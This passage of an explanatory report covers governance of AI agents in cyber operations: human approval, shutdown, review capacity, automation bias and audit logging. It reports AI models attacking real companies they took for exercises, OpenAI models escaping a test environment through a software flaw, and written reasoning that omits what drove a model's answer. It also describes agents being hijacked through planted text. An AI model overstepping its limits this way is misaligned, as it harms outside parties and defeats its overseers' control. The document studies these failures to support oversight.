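Anthropic first described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models, but by September it had changed its mind. Its researchers reran parts of the incidents with altered evidence. Mythos 5 carried on even when the text made it clearer that the environment was real, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic now calls the behaviour misaligned, citing recklessness and a bias towards evidence that the targets were simulated. Even the research model's good behaviour may have been luck, because it continued the attack in most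 of the reruns.

Other companies had similar problems. OpenAI's models used a previously unknown software flaw to escape an isolated test environment, then got into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. CNN reported in August that Meta had confirmed one of its models hacked another company during testing. The Indian Express reported in September that Google's Gemini had hacked three companies. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the live internet in a UK government test, after the testers had deliberately given it internet access.

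The sentence "you have no internet access" describes a network but doesn't forbid anything. When the description turned out to be wrong, the models had no instruction about what to leave alone, so they relied on clues such as a shared name or a working connection. Military orders contain similar descriptions, such as "This segment contains only Army computers", which becomes false when a contractor plugs in a laptop.

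A clear prohibition would probably have helped, though not reliably. When Anthropic added clues that the attack was unauthorised, Opus 4.7 went ahead much less often. But Anthropic also built a simulated exercise that could not be solved within the stated scope. It reports that when it recreated this test, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for two newer models. The setting was artificial and Anthropic is cautious about the figures, but they are far too high to rely on such a limit to protect a clinic.

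An enforced boundary, such as a firewall that blocked all outside traffic or a permission check on each tool request, would have closed the path that the Claude models used. OpenAI's case shows that strong models can sometimes break such a boundary, so someone still has to monitor the traffic.

Anthropic has since hardened its test environments, expanded its monitoring, added tests for this behaviour and set requirements for outside partners that run unreleased models without cyber safeguards. In trials, its new monitors, which block actions in real time, reliably caught the incidents. Anthropic says the filters on its public products would also have blocked the three main incidents. This is less reassuring for a cyber command, because it would probably have to switch off some of those filters to use the model for attacks.

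### Data and models that pass to another user

A limit on an AI system can also fail when its user changes. An NSA analyst and an FBI agent may both have lawful access to the same intercepts but have to follow different rules for searching them. If they use the same model, the software has to check the user's authority at login and again each time it retrieves a document. Shared memory is a particular danger because the system could save notes from the analyst's session and use them to answer the agent, passing information between agencies without anyone deciding to release it.

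An agency that trains a model on restricted messages and then shares the model may also be sharing some of the messages, because models can reproduce parts of their training data. A label on the original file does not prevent this. The safest rule is to restrict the model as tightly as the most restricted item in its training data, although this will make some models hard to share.

Coalitions add limits based on nationality. American documents carry markings that bar foreigners or name the countries that may see them, and an agency that receives another country's intelligence normally needs that country's consent to pass it on. In the clinic case, the United States might want to warn its ally about the server but know of the intruder only through a third country. An agent that drafts the warning should have only releasable facts in its working text, because telling a model to keep a secret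 it has just read is another stated boundary.

Even if allies share everything, they may not be able to act together. NATO Allied Command Transformation, the headquarters that develops NATO's future methods, warns that different national readings of the law can complicate joint work. A British officer might approve an operation that a French colleague considers a breach of sovereignty. An AI agent shared by both countries would then need to track whose order it was carrying out, and follow the stricter rule for any step that needs both countries.

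### Microsoft and the Israeli intelligence unit

A vendor can also withdraw the system from a user. In August 2025 The Guardian reported that Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit, was using Microsoft's Azure cloud to store phone calls collected through mass surveillance of Palestinians in Gaza and the West Bank. Microsoft (2025) said that its standard terms prohibited this and hired a law firm to investigate. In September its president, Smith, told staff that the company had disabled specific storage and AI services for a unit of the Israeli defence ministry. His message, *Update on ongoing Microsoft review*, says that evidence supported parts of The Guardian's report, including the ministry's use of storage in the Netherlands and of AI services.

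Microsoft reached this conclusion by examining its own accounts, internal documents and messages, without reading any of the customer's files. Smith credited The Guardian with providing information that the company couldn't get because of its privacy commitments. A vendor with a clear rule against mass surveillance can therefore still depend on a newspaper to find out that a customer is breaking it. A vendor would probably see even less on a classified network run by the customer.

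Microsoft also withdrew too late to control the data. The unit appears to have moved the calls out of the Netherlands within days of the first report and planned to put them on Amazon's cloud, according to sources quoted by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. Neither Amazon nor the Israeli military commented to The Guardian. Microsoft's terms restricted the unit only on Microsoft's machines, so the surveillance could continue elsewhere. A vendor can instead exclude an agency from the start, as OpenAI did with the NSA in its Pentagon contract.

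### Private firms in government cyber operations

The US government is extending its own authority to companies. In a White House memorandum of 12 August, *Expanding Capabilities to Combat Transnational Cyber-Enabled Crime* (2026), President Trump created a programme in which vetted American firms spy on and disrupt foreign criminal groups online. The firms act under law enforcement authority, and the programme's two directors, one from the Justice Department and one from Homeland Security, must approve each operation in writing before it starts. They may not approve anything likely to kill or seriously injure someone, or to count as a use of force under international law.

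The programme separates the boundaries more clearly than most public documents do. If a firm discovers that it has gone beyond the approved operation, it must stop, limit its use of any data it has collected and notify the government. The memorandum's three examples are accidentally targeting a US person, a computer in the United States, or a computer that a US person controls. A computer may fit only one of the last two categories, since an American company may run its server in Frankfurt and a Russian gang may rent one in Dallas.

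All three examples protect American interests. A foreign clinic isn't on the list, though it would still be covered if the approved plan excluded its data. The Justice Department must also review in advance any activity that raises questions of international law, but it can consider only the server's known users.

Identifying the target is another weak point. The programme excludes groups that are part of a foreign government or wholly under its direction, but officials are to assume that a group is independent unless clear intelligence shows otherwise. This makes approval easier when nobody knows who is behind an attack, but it also increases the chance that a private company will hack a foreign intelligence service by mistake.

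The memorandum does not bar the firms from using AI agents, as Just Security's *AI-Cyber Operations* points out. The article recommends testing the agents in realistic simulated networks, giving operators a way to shut them down, and starting with a narrow set of targets. CSIS's *The Presidential Memo on Combating Transnational Cybercrime* criticises the memorandum for omitting details that the programme needs to succeed. Detailed procedures were due by 11 October.

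The procedures will need to address what counts as discovering a mistake, because a firm's duty to stop begins only then. Opus 4.7 attacked the wrong company while its reasoning treated that company as a legitimate target, and an agent left to run unattended may never report this kind of mistake. The procedures could instead require software outside the agent to compare every new address with the approved plan and pause the operation when one doesn't match.

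## Human approval, interruption and shutdown

"Overriding" an AI system can mean pausing an operation, approving an action beforehand, reversing its effects or permitting something the rules forbid. These are separate powers, and one person rarely holds them all. For example, a supervisor who can stop an agent within seconds may be unable to undo what it did a minute earlier.

Cyber commands don't publish who holds which power. For the agent that isolates suspicious computers on an Army network, a sensible arrangement might look like this:

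| Power | Who holds it | What that person needs to know | How long it takes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve in advance | The approver named in the order | The evidence, who depends on the computer, and the alternatives | Minutes, plus any wait for a free reviewer |
| Stop an action under way | The operator on shift | What the agent is doing and how far it has got | Seconds, if somebody is watching |
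| Reverse the effects | Network administrators | How each system was set up before the agent changed it | Minutes for a firewall rule, days for a damaged database; impossible for a leaked secret |
| Permit what the rules forbid | The commander who issued the order, or a superior | Why the rule exists, whom it protects and what the law allows | Hours or longer, unless officials prepared for the case |

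An approval can go out of date before a system acts on it. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* gives the example of a brigade that sends a drone swarm against a formation of enemy tanks spotted 20 minutes earlier. By the time the swarm arrives, the tanks have scattered, and it is unclear whether the swarm may hunt them one by one. In cyber operations, an intruder can abandon a rented server even faster, and the next customer at the same address may be a clinic. An approval for a cyber action should therefore name one target and expire soon.

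Stopping an agent requires a live view of its work and a connection to it. The operators of ECHOTRIBBLE, the Army's planned self-copying agent, might have neither. Reversal depends on preparation, because administrators can restore only what somebody backed up or recorded. The power to make exceptions stops at statutes, which no commander or department can waive. (A vendor may also be able to disable the model, which is a matter for the contract.)

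### When stopping does harm

Stopping an AI agent halfway through a change can leave a network in a worse state than before the change began or after it finished. Suppose an agent is replacing the passwords that 100 servers use to talk to each other, and an operator stops it after 40. Those 40 servers may now refuse connections from the other 60, and a supply system could fail without any attack.

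Removing an intruder is similar. Defenders often try to find all the intruder's ways in and close them at the same time. If someone halts the agent after it has closed half of them, the intruder can still use the rest and now knows that the defenders are active.

An interrupted attack can leave software running on a foreign computer with nobody controlling it. The computer's owner may find and study the software, or another hacker may reuse it. If an AI agent is deleting malware from a server that also holds a clinic's patient records, a sudden stop could corrupt the records.

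Shutting down a defensive agent removes whatever protection it was maintaining. If the agent isolates infected laptops for ten minutes at a time and keeps renewing the isolation, all of them will be back on the network within ten minutes of the shutdown. If the isolation is permanent, laptops the agent isolated by mistake will also stay cut off, and staff may not know which ones to reconnect. Dotterrer, Hauptman and colleagues warn in *Grand Challenges in Agentic AI for Cyber Operations* (2026) that a wrong defensive action can disrupt friendly systems or open gaps for an adversary. A badly timed shutdown can do the same, and an attacker who knows what triggers a shutdown may try to cause one.

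Operators therefore need several kinds of stop. They can bar the agent from starting anything new while it finishes the current step, or return the network to the last safe point. If somebody has hijacked the agent, it makes sense to cut off its account at once, because nobody can trust it to clean up after itself. In every case, a person has to take over the protections that the agent was running. The agent also needs a way to abort a task itself. The early version of Claude Opus 4.6 that broke into outside systems in January did so after it was unable to abort its task.

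### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The Pentagon's best-known rules on human control are in Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), but they don't cover cyber operations. The directive's list of exclusions begins with "autonomous or semi-autonomous cyberspace capabilities", so neither the Army's defensive agents nor ECHOTRIBBLE would need approval under it. The directive is still the fullest public American text on human control, and officials and senators borrow its language.

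The directive's central rule is that designers must let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It doesn't define "appropriate". As Just Security explains, American diplomats said in 2016 that the phrase was deliberately flexible, because the right amount of judgment depends on the situation.

The rules on controls require a weapon to complete its attack within a period and an area that match the commander's intentions. If it can't, it must end the attack or get further input from an operator. Trained operators must be able to understand the controls, see the system's status and follow clear procedures for switching functions on and off.

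The directive defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention. Most such weapons need two rounds of senior approval. The under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve a weapon before formal development begins. Before it enters service, the under secretary for policy and the vice chairman must approve it again, along with the under secretary for acquisition. Substantial changes to the algorithms, targets or operating environment trigger a new review.

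Some weapons are exempt from the senior review, including those that engage only targets an operator has selected and certain supervised systems that protect bases or crewed vehicles from "time-critical or saturation attacks". The supervised systems may engage equipment but not people, and an operator must be able to intervene before the damage becomes unacceptable.

In cases of urgent military need, any of the reviewing officials can ask the deputy secretary of defense to waive the senior review. The clause sets no expiry date for a waiver. Under a waiver, designers must still design for human judgment, but the senior review no longer checks that they have.

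The directive's text doesn't require a person in the loop, although a Defense Department official said in NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* that the directive has always kept one there. It contains a procedure for approving weapons that choose their own targets, and a commander could exercise "appropriate" judgment by deciding when and where to activate one.

The directive has rules on approval, interruption and exceptions, and none on reversing an attack's effects. Leaving this out makes sense for missiles, but a version for cyber operations would need such a rule, because many cyber actions can be reversed if someone has prepared for it.

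### The revision ordered for September 2026

The update of Directive 3000.09 that NSPM-11 ordered was due on 3 September, with yearly reviews after that. On 24 July, Just Security described the update as pending. No revised version had become public by early December, so the latest public text is still the one from January 2023, and it is unclear what has changed or whether cyber operations are still exempt. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reports on plans for a new headquarters for the military's drones but doesn't mention a new directive.

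The department may have finished the revision without releasing it. In April it approved a new targeting doctrine that was not publicly known until Bloomberg reviewed a copy. According to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a reprint of Bloomberg's report, the doctrine describes an expected move from systems in which a person initiates actions to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". The speed of war may require completely autonomous systems, according to the doctrine, but relying on AI alone raises serious moral and legal dilemmas. A Pentagon official replied that a human is always in the loop for "critical operational decisions", but it is unclear whether these include cutting off an Army laptop.

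Senator Ruben Gallego asked Defense Secretary Hegseth in June how the department would prevent unintended harm under the new policy. In his letter, he argued that a foreign adversary could trigger accidents by manipulating hastily fielded systems, according to DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy*. Michael Horowitz, who worked on updating the directive at the Pentagon in 2022, is less worried about the revision. He told NOTUS that he trusts the military to insist on reliable weapons, but he would like Congress to require by law that humans make decisions about force.

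The Senate's version of the defence bill would forbid the military from using AI to plan attacks unless the process includes "appropriate levels of human judgment". The bill doesn't define that phrase either. If "attacks" includes cyber attacks, the bill would apply the directive's standard to operations that the directive exempts.

### How Army Cyber Command supervises its agents

Without a directive that covers cyber agents, each command sets its own practice. Lieutenant General Eubank described Army Cyber Command's practice in October. Each team of agents checks in daily with a human team, which checks the agents' work and retrains them if necessary, according to MeriTalk (2026). Eubank's staff gradually give the agents more autonomy as they perform well.

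A daily check is a review after the fact, because an agent could take thousands of actions between meetings. Eubank said that a human remains in the loop, which suggests that people also approve some actions while the agent is working, but he didn't specify which.

It is sensible to loosen control over an agent gradually if the command can tighten it again. But an agent's record becomes a less reliable guide after retraining, because the agent may behave differently on tasks it used to do well. Under Directive 3000.09, a substantial change to a weapon's algorithms requires a new senior review. At Army Cyber Command, decisions about what agents may do on their own happen "daily and weekly inside headquarters".

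The Army is already buying a more autonomous system through Project Griffin, meant to detect malicious activity on Army networks and respond to it. More than 100 companies applied, and in October the Army was about to choose two. Brandon Pugh, the Army's principal cyber adviser, said the system would respond within parameters set by a human operator. So people would approve the parameters in advance but not each action, and would be on the loop when the system acts.

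### More autonomy in wartime

Pugh and Eubank have also proposed a "risk continuum", under which agents would get more freedom in war than in peacetime. The idea came out of a wargame with executives from 14 technology companies, described in Breaking Defense's *Army plans fast follow-up to AI cyber wargame with industry*. In the scenario, a 2027 crisis in the Indo-Pacific has become a cyber war, and the adversary's AI launches repeated attacks that adapt faster than human defenders can respond. Eubank wrote down 19 lessons, none of which was a product to buy. The biggest was that the Army had to decide how much risk to accept when it uses agents.

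The exercise was a discussion, not a simulation. Its organisers assumed that the attacks would outpace people, and nobody tested whether autonomous defenders would do better. The exercise explains why the Army wants a continuum but gives little evidence of where the limits should be. The Army has not published a policy.

Any such policy would have to specify who can declare that the looser wartime rules apply, to which networks, and for how long. An adversary might fake a large attack to trigger those rules and then exploit the agents' greater freedom. Without an end date, the looser rules may also outlast the emergency.

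Delay and mistakes both do more harm in wartime. For example, an agent that wrongly disconnects a supply system may stop ammunition from arriving. The continuum therefore makes most sense for actions where war makes delay much more harmful but not mistakes. Directive 3000.09 already makes a similar allowance for supervised weapons that defend a base against a saturation attack. The Army could do the same for agents on its own computers without giving them more freedom on anyone else's.

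### Speed against approval

An attack can succeed while the defender waits for human approval. An intruder who copies files at 100 megabytes a second takes 18 gigabytes during a three-minute review. The attacker may also be using AI that needs little human direction. In September 2025, Anthropic detected hackers who had used Claude in this way to attack several networks at once. Eubank told reporters that it is "just unrealistic" to tell people to patch faster against such tools, and asked how the Army could reach a point where "we're not limited by human speed".

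People under pressure also make bad decisions. In 1988, the American warship USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner. According to *What is Human in Judgment* (Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin, 2026), the ship's computer system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew rejected the identification. Requiring human approval would not have helped, because the crew made the error.

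One reason to require human approval is that agents make mistakes at machine speed too. A person may also know things that aren't in the network records, such as that a clinic moved its appointment system last week. And intruders can still hijack an agent through text they leave behind. Dotterrer and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind broke 12 published defences against manipulation, with success rates above 90%. Newer models resist manipulation better, but an agent that regularly reads hostile files will probably be hijacked eventually. A human approver provides a separate check, at least if they look at the evidence itself and not only at the agent's summary.

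The argument for speed is convincing mainly for reversible actions on the Army's own network, and the argument for approval mainly for actions that are permanent or affect other people's computers. An order might also let the agent isolate 20 laptops an hour and require approval for more, because isolating one is trivial but isolating 5,000 at once could close a base.

### How much a review team can check

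Approval also depends on having enough people. Suppose that an agent proposes 2,000 actions a day and that six reviewers each work an eight-hour shift, spending three minutes on each action:

```
6 reviewers × 480 minutes ÷ 3 minutes = 960 actions reviewed
960 ÷ 2,000                           = 48% of all actions
48% × 70% of bad actions noticed      = 33.6% of bad actions caught
```

The last line assumes that reviewers notice 70% of the bad actions they see, and that bad actions are equally common among the proposals they don't see. The team then catches about a third of all bad actions. If the system allows the 1,040 unreviewed proposals by default, about two thirds of the bad actions go ahead, but if it holds them, more than half of the agent's work is never carried out.

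Reviewing every action would take 13 people a total of 100 hours a day, and they would still miss 30% of the bad ones. Six people could review every action if they spent only 86 seconds on each. But if rushing cut the share of bad actions they notice from 70% to 35%, they would catch hardly more than before.

Sorting the actions by risk helps more. If only 400 a day are risky enough to need approval, the same six people have about seven minutes for each. But whoever writes the sorting rules may classify a harmful action as routine, and then no reviewer will see it.

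These averages also overstate how well the team could cope, because attacks come in bursts. If the six people cover the whole day in three shifts, two are on duty at any time and can handle 40 proposed actions an hour. An attack that generates 500 in an hour would overwhelm them when their judgement matters most.

### Whether reviewers notice mistakes

The 70% figure is invented and could be much too high. Automation bias is the tendency to rely on an automated system more than its accuracy justifies. Perry World House's *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* treats it as the main danger when people and machines work together. The opposite mistake, rejecting a machine's good advice, is called algorithm aversion.

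Horowitz and Kahn (2023) ran the largest experiment on this in a national security setting, reported in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*. They recruited 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants had 7 or 10 seconds to decide whether each pictured aircraft was friendly or hostile. In most rounds they then received advice, supposedly from an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers randomly made the advice right or wrong.

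People with the least knowledge and experience of AI had a 20% chance of changing their answer after advice from the algorithm, compared with 25% for people with a moderate background and 16% for those with the most. Changing an answer wasn't always an error, since the advice was often right, but the pattern fits the idea that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in AI. Participants were also slightly more likely to switch if they had read that the algorithm had been extensively tested, so a good reputation may make reviewers less careful.

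The participants were members of the public. In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues repeated the experiment with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were of similar age and had attended university. They focused on the easier rounds, in which participants could check the answer by eye.

| Result | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
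| Followed wrong AI advice, share of all trials counted | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Rejected correct AI advice, share of all trials counted | 44.4% | 45.1% |
| Estimated chance of following the AI's advice when it was wrong | 8.3% | 18.2% |

The last row is the most relevant to a reviewer because it counts only trials where the AI was wrong and adjusts for differences such as age, sex and knowledge of AI. The cadets did much better, but they still followed about one wrong recommendation in twelve. They also paid more attention to whether the adviser was well tested than to whether it was human or a machine.

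Training may explain the cadets' advantage, but the study can't prove it because the two samples differed in other ways. West Point selects its students, the cadets all attended an American academy while the public sample came from nine countries, and the two surveys were three years apart. Horowitz, one of the researchers, told Defense One (2026) that the cadets' training is "probably not representative of the average military right now".

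The results may be too optimistic for a cyber command. Participants gave their own answer before they saw the advice, and people tend to stick to an answer they have already given. A reviewer who opens an agent's request usually sees the recommendation first. The experiment also lasted only minutes, whereas each of the six reviewers in the example would judge 160 actions in a shift. Kahn and colleagues cite earlier research in which people made more of these errors with a consistently accurate system than with one whose accuracy varied. If that holds for cyber agents, reviewers will catch mistakes less reliably as the agent makes fewer of them. A command could ask reviewers to record their own view of the evidence before they see the recommendation, though this would slow the review.

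The high rate of rejecting good advice matters too. If 20 of the 2,000 daily actions were bad, the six reviewers would catch about seven of them. If they also refused 5% of the good actions they saw, they would block about 48, some of which might have stopped an intruder.

Even a careful reviewer can judge only what the system presents. War on the Rocks (2026) distinguishes automation bias, in which a commander sees several options and gives too much weight to the one the machine recommends, from a process that removes options before the commander sees them. For example, a screen that offers only a yes-or-no choice about isolating a computer hides the option of blocking a single address. More training won't help a reviewer who never learns that there was an alternative.

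A standing policy can have the same effect as individual bias. Kahn and colleagues think early reports about Lavender, the Israeli targeting system, were probably wrong to suggest that officers had only seconds to decide on a strike. They attribute the controversial results to the confidence level that commanders had agreed to accept. If they are right, a more attentive officer who followed the policy would have approved many of the same targets.

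### The control deficit

Dotterrer and colleagues, of the Army Cyber Institute at West Point, see human oversight as part of a wider "control deficit", a growing gap between what cyber agents can do and people's ability to use them responsibly. The deficit has four parts: technical weaknesses, operators' lack of trust in the agents, inadequate rules, and the risk that adversaries will use the same technology.

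They argue that these problems make each other worse. Operators don't trust agents they can't understand or secure, so organisations delay using them. Without experience of real use, officials can't write good rules. Meanwhile, adversaries adopt the technology, which increases the pressure to deploy agents before anybody has fixed the original weaknesses.

The argument rests on the expert judgement of four researchers, who reviewed the literature and met weekly for three months. They didn't measure the gap or test whether the parts interact as they describe. The Army's own conduct only partly fits their account. Task Force Lexington put agents on a live network within about six months of its creation, so distrust has not delayed deployment there much, and pressure from adversaries seems to have had a stronger influence.

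The researchers also disagree with the Army's leaders about where autonomy is safest. Eubank and Pugh want to expand it in defence, but Dotterrer and colleagues think that defensive agents face the more fundamental technical problems, because they must work continuously on a changing network they can only partly see. For attacks, they recommend teams in which people direct the mission and agents carry out the steps. Part of their argument is that agents trained by trial and error in simulated networks often can't cope with a network of a different size. This applies less to agents built on language models, but both kinds have difficulty working with incomplete and outdated information.

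Their position on oversight is close to the arithmetic above: checking every action wastes the speed that agents offer, while checking too rarely lets errors build up. They suggest that agents should flag the decisions they are least sure about for human review. This would reduce the reviewers' workload but miss confident mistakes. Claude Opus 4.7, which attacked a real company that it mistook for part of an exercise, might not have flagged the attack. A limit on which computers the agent can reach doesn't depend on the agent's confidence.

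## Records that let an action be traced

Army Cyber Command's staff check their AI agents' work once a day, so they depend on records of what the agents did between checks. Traceability means being able to reconstruct which model, data, instructions and people produced an output or action. Without it, an investigator may know that something went wrong but not whether the fault lay with the model, a source, a rule or the person who approved the result.

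### What to record

The logs that most computers already keep are of limited use for tracing an AI system's actions. Defense Department settings for one common operating system require audit records to establish when and where an event happened, its type, its source and its outcome, according to ATO Pathways, a website that republishes the settings. An entry such as "account 2281 published a report at 14:40, successful" might well comply, but it would contain no information about the model that drafted the report or the documents the model used.

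Agencies don't publish their log formats, so the entry below is invented. It covers one step in drafting an intelligence report. A real system would probably split this information across several linked entries.

```
entry          RPT-0417, step 9
time           12 Nov 2026, 14:06:31 UTC
user           analyst 2281, naval desk
authority      foreign intelligence
model          drafting model 3.2, fingerprint 9f4c...
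settings       temperature 0.2
instructions   standing set 17, plus "Summarise new naval activity"
tool call      search("navy", last 7 days) -> 2 documents
retrieved      88213-EN   machine translation of 88213-FR, translator 5.1
               90377-EN   harbour schedule, English original
rule checks    release markings: pass
               US-person filter: pass
               every claim has a source: pass
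output         "The navy is holding an unannounced exercise." [88213-EN]
approver       senior analyst 1140, signed 14:31:08, opened draft only
effect         report sent 14:40 to 3 commands
previous       entry fingerprint c07a...
```

The version number matters because the Pentagon wants new models within 30 days of their release, so "the drafting model" could refer to several different models in one year. Temperature controls how much randomness goes into the choice of words, which can make the same request produce a different answer the next day, so the log has to contain the output itself.

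Each log entry includes a fingerprint of the previous entry, a short code computed from its contents that changes if anyone alters them. If someone edits or deletes an entry, the fingerprint in the next entry no longer matches the entry before it. Someone who controls the whole log could recompute every fingerprint, so another office should hold a copy of the latest one.

For an agent that changes a network, the effect field also needs the previous state of each system, so that administrators can restore it.

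### Tracing a mistranslated source

Two days after the report goes out, a naval attaché says that the fleet never left harbour. Investigators start with the false sentence and find the entry that records how it was produced. The entry cites only one source, 88213-EN, a machine translation of an intercepted French message from a supplier: "The routers will be delivered before the end of the exercise."

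A linguist opens the original and immediately finds the mistake. The French word *exercice* can mean a military exercise, but it is also the normal word for a financial year. The supplier was promising to deliver before the end of the financial year.

The entry also helps divide responsibility. The drafting model repeated what was in the translation, so replacing that model would not fix the problem. The rule check confirmed that the claim had a source but could not assess whether the source was reliable. The senior analyst approved the report after opening only the draft. Even if the analyst had opened the translation, it would have looked fine, so the agency needs both more careful approvers and a way to flag unchecked machine translations.

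Investigators can then search for every output that used 88213-EN. They find a second report, which cites the first as confirmation of the exercise. A reader who saw both would have counted two independent sources when there was only one, an old problem in intelligence work known as circular reporting. Investigators also search for other messages in which translator 5.1 turned *exercice* into "exercise". If the log had named only the user and the finished report, they would have had to rely on people's memories to do any of this.

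### What the American rules require

The rules closest to this example were written for human analysts. *Intelligence Community Directive 203* and *Intelligence Community Directive 206*, both from 2015, set the standards for finished analysis. Analysts must cite their sources, describe the sources' quality and credibility, express uncertainty, and separate the evidence from their own assumptions and judgements. These duties apply whether a person or a program wrote the first draft. The false report cited its source, but a proper description would also have shown readers that the source was an unchecked machine translation.

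The Pentagon committed to traceability in February 2020, when it formally adopted five AI ethics principles, according to a notice on the DoW CIO website. The principles require AI to be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. "Traceable" means that the relevant staff have an appropriate understanding of the technology and how it was developed, with auditable methods, data sources and design documents. This mostly concerns how a system was built, and doesn't clearly require a record of each action the system takes.

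The principle's current force is uncertain. Hegseth's January 2026 strategy neither mentions the five principles nor repeals them, but it orders officials to align all existing AI guidance with it. Defense One (2026) noted that the strategy does not mention the ethical use of AI. Yet on 27 May Air Combat Command's *Data and Artificial Intelligence (AI) Governance* (2026), a mandatory instruction for a major part of the Air Force, restated all five principles. It kept the substance of "traceable" and added "ideological neutrality" to "equitable". So the principle probably still stands, and at least one large command treats it as binding. Because the principle isn't a statute, the department's Barrier Removal Board could presumably waive it for a particular project.

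The Department of War's *Accelerated Mission Software* (2026), the September instruction on AI-written code, is newer and more precise. It requires software teams to record significant datasets, as well as the models and versions they used to generate or test software. This record goes into a package of evidence about the software, with a list of its components and a verifiable history of how the team built it. AI coding tools must let designated authorities audit and monitor their use. Developers stay fully accountable for code that AI writes. Harper (2026), in *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development*, reads this as a sign that staff could be held responsible if things go badly.

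The instruction would help investigators trace a bug that a coding model had introduced into the translator, but not the mistranslation itself, because it doesn't cover individual outputs. It also excludes software funded from research and prototype budgets until that software moves into acquisition or operational use. This exclusion could apply to an experimental agent for some time, but not to one working on a live network. The instruction doesn't change the Director of National Intelligence's authority over the protection of intelligence systems.

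In May, OMB's *Ensuring Effective and Efficient Agency Logging and Network Visibility* (2026) replaced the 2021 logging rules for civilian agencies. It does not apply to national security systems, according to Security Boulevard's *Knowing What You Know* (2026). Under the White House's NSPM-12, those systems must instead meet or exceed the standards of NIST, the civilian standards institute, unless the Committee on National Security Systems (CNSS) decides otherwise. CNSS's *Categorization and Control Selection for National Security Systems* (2022) sets out the committee's own method for choosing a system's security controls. The committee also has an instruction on managing audit records across these systems, which CSIAC's *Changelog for the DoD Cybersecurity Policy Chart* lists as a December 2024 addition.

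NSPM-12 ordered the committee to review all its policies within 90 days and to finish withdrawing or harmonising them within another 90, or by about 9 December. Nobody outside the government can yet tell which logging rules will remain in force. The public text of NSPM-11 contains no logging rule. It defines "AI incident response", which includes analysing and recovering from malfunctions and data spills, but the term does not appear again in that text, though it may in the classified annex.

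### Why a trace is not an explanation

The log shows that the drafting model was given two documents, the faulty translation and a harbour schedule that listed every ship at its berth. Like any trace, it establishes what happened, but not why the model relied on the translation and ignored the schedule.

An investigator cannot rely on a model's own explanation of why it acted, or on the reasoning that many models write before they answer. That reasoning is also generated text, and developers mostly train it to lead to good answers, not to describe the model's internal calculation accurately.

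*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) traces the internal steps by which Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. One part of the model estimated the rough size of the answer while another worked out the last digit. When asked how it had done the sum, the model instead described carrying the one, as children learn to do at school.

In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) measured how often a model's written reasoning leaves out something that influenced its answer. They added hints to test questions and looked at cases where a model changed its answer to match the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned the hint in only 25% of these cases, and DeepSeek R1's in 39%. Both models are old, so the rates don't carry over to current ones, but there is still no general guarantee that written reasoning is complete.

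Logging the reasoning is still worthwhile, because it can give investigators a lead. Claude Opus 4.7's reasoning showed that the model had recognised a real company and assumed that the company was part of an exercise. But investigators should test such leads. In the naval case, they could change "exercise" to "financial year" in the translation and run the request again 20 times. If the false claim disappears every time, the translation very likely caused it. They could also put the harbour schedule first to see whether the order mattered. Both tests need the exact model that wrote the report, so an agency has to keep old versions after it stops using them.

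### Secrecy, privacy and storage

A complete log is dangerous if an adversary obtains it, because the searches reveal what the agency wants to know, the sources reveal how it finds out, and the rule checks reveal which actions the system would refuse. The log should have at least as much protection as the most sensitive item in it, which also makes it harder to show to anyone outside the agency.

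Privacy rules can conflict with tracing. Agencies must eventually delete many intercepted messages, especially those about US persons. If the log contains the full text of every document the model retrieved, deleting the original leaves a copy in the log. An agency can instead store only a document number and a fingerprint, but then the evidence is lost when the original is deleted. In the naval case, that would have left the linguist with nothing to read. A reasonable compromise is to keep the full text of sources that support a published report or an action, under strict access rules, and let the rest expire. The September instruction takes a similar approach to software evidence, directing teams to mark sensitive material and minimise personal data.

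Records of an action can be split across networks with different classification levels. If an intercepted message is on a top-secret network and the report based on it is on a secret one, the log on the secret network can contain a reference number for the message, but an investigator without the higher clearance can't open it. Each network may also keep its own logs. The investigator can put the events in order only if somebody has access to all the levels and the clocks and reference numbers match.

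Storage is a smaller problem for AI records than for network records. Suppose an agent takes 2,000 actions a day, each action needs 30 passes through the model, and each pass involves 200 kilobytes of text:

```
2,000 × 30 × 200 KB         = 12 GB a day, or about 4.4 TB a year
100 MB per second × 1 day   = 8.6 TB of network traffic
```

One large hard disk could hold several years of the agent's text, but a full copy of the traffic on one busy link would fill it in days. CyberScoop's *White House charts new course for federal agencies and cybersecurity logging* (2026) reports that OMB, referring to network data, complained that keeping "vast quantities of logging data without clear utility" had been neither feasible nor cost-effective for most agencies.

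Civilian agencies must now submit updated, risk-based logging plans, according to Federal News Network's *OMB revamps cyber event logging requirements* (2026). On military systems that follow the settings described above, each system's security plan sets how long administrators keep logs. A few months would be too short for many investigations. American officials said in 2024 that Chinese hackers had kept access to some critical infrastructure networks for at least five years, and lawsuits can take as long.

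### Who can read the logs

| Reader | What they can see | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Commanders and agency heads | Logs of their own systems | They have little reason to publicise their own mistakes |
| Inspectors general | In principle, all of an agency's records | The defense secretary can block a Pentagon investigation on security grounds, but must give Congress the reasons |
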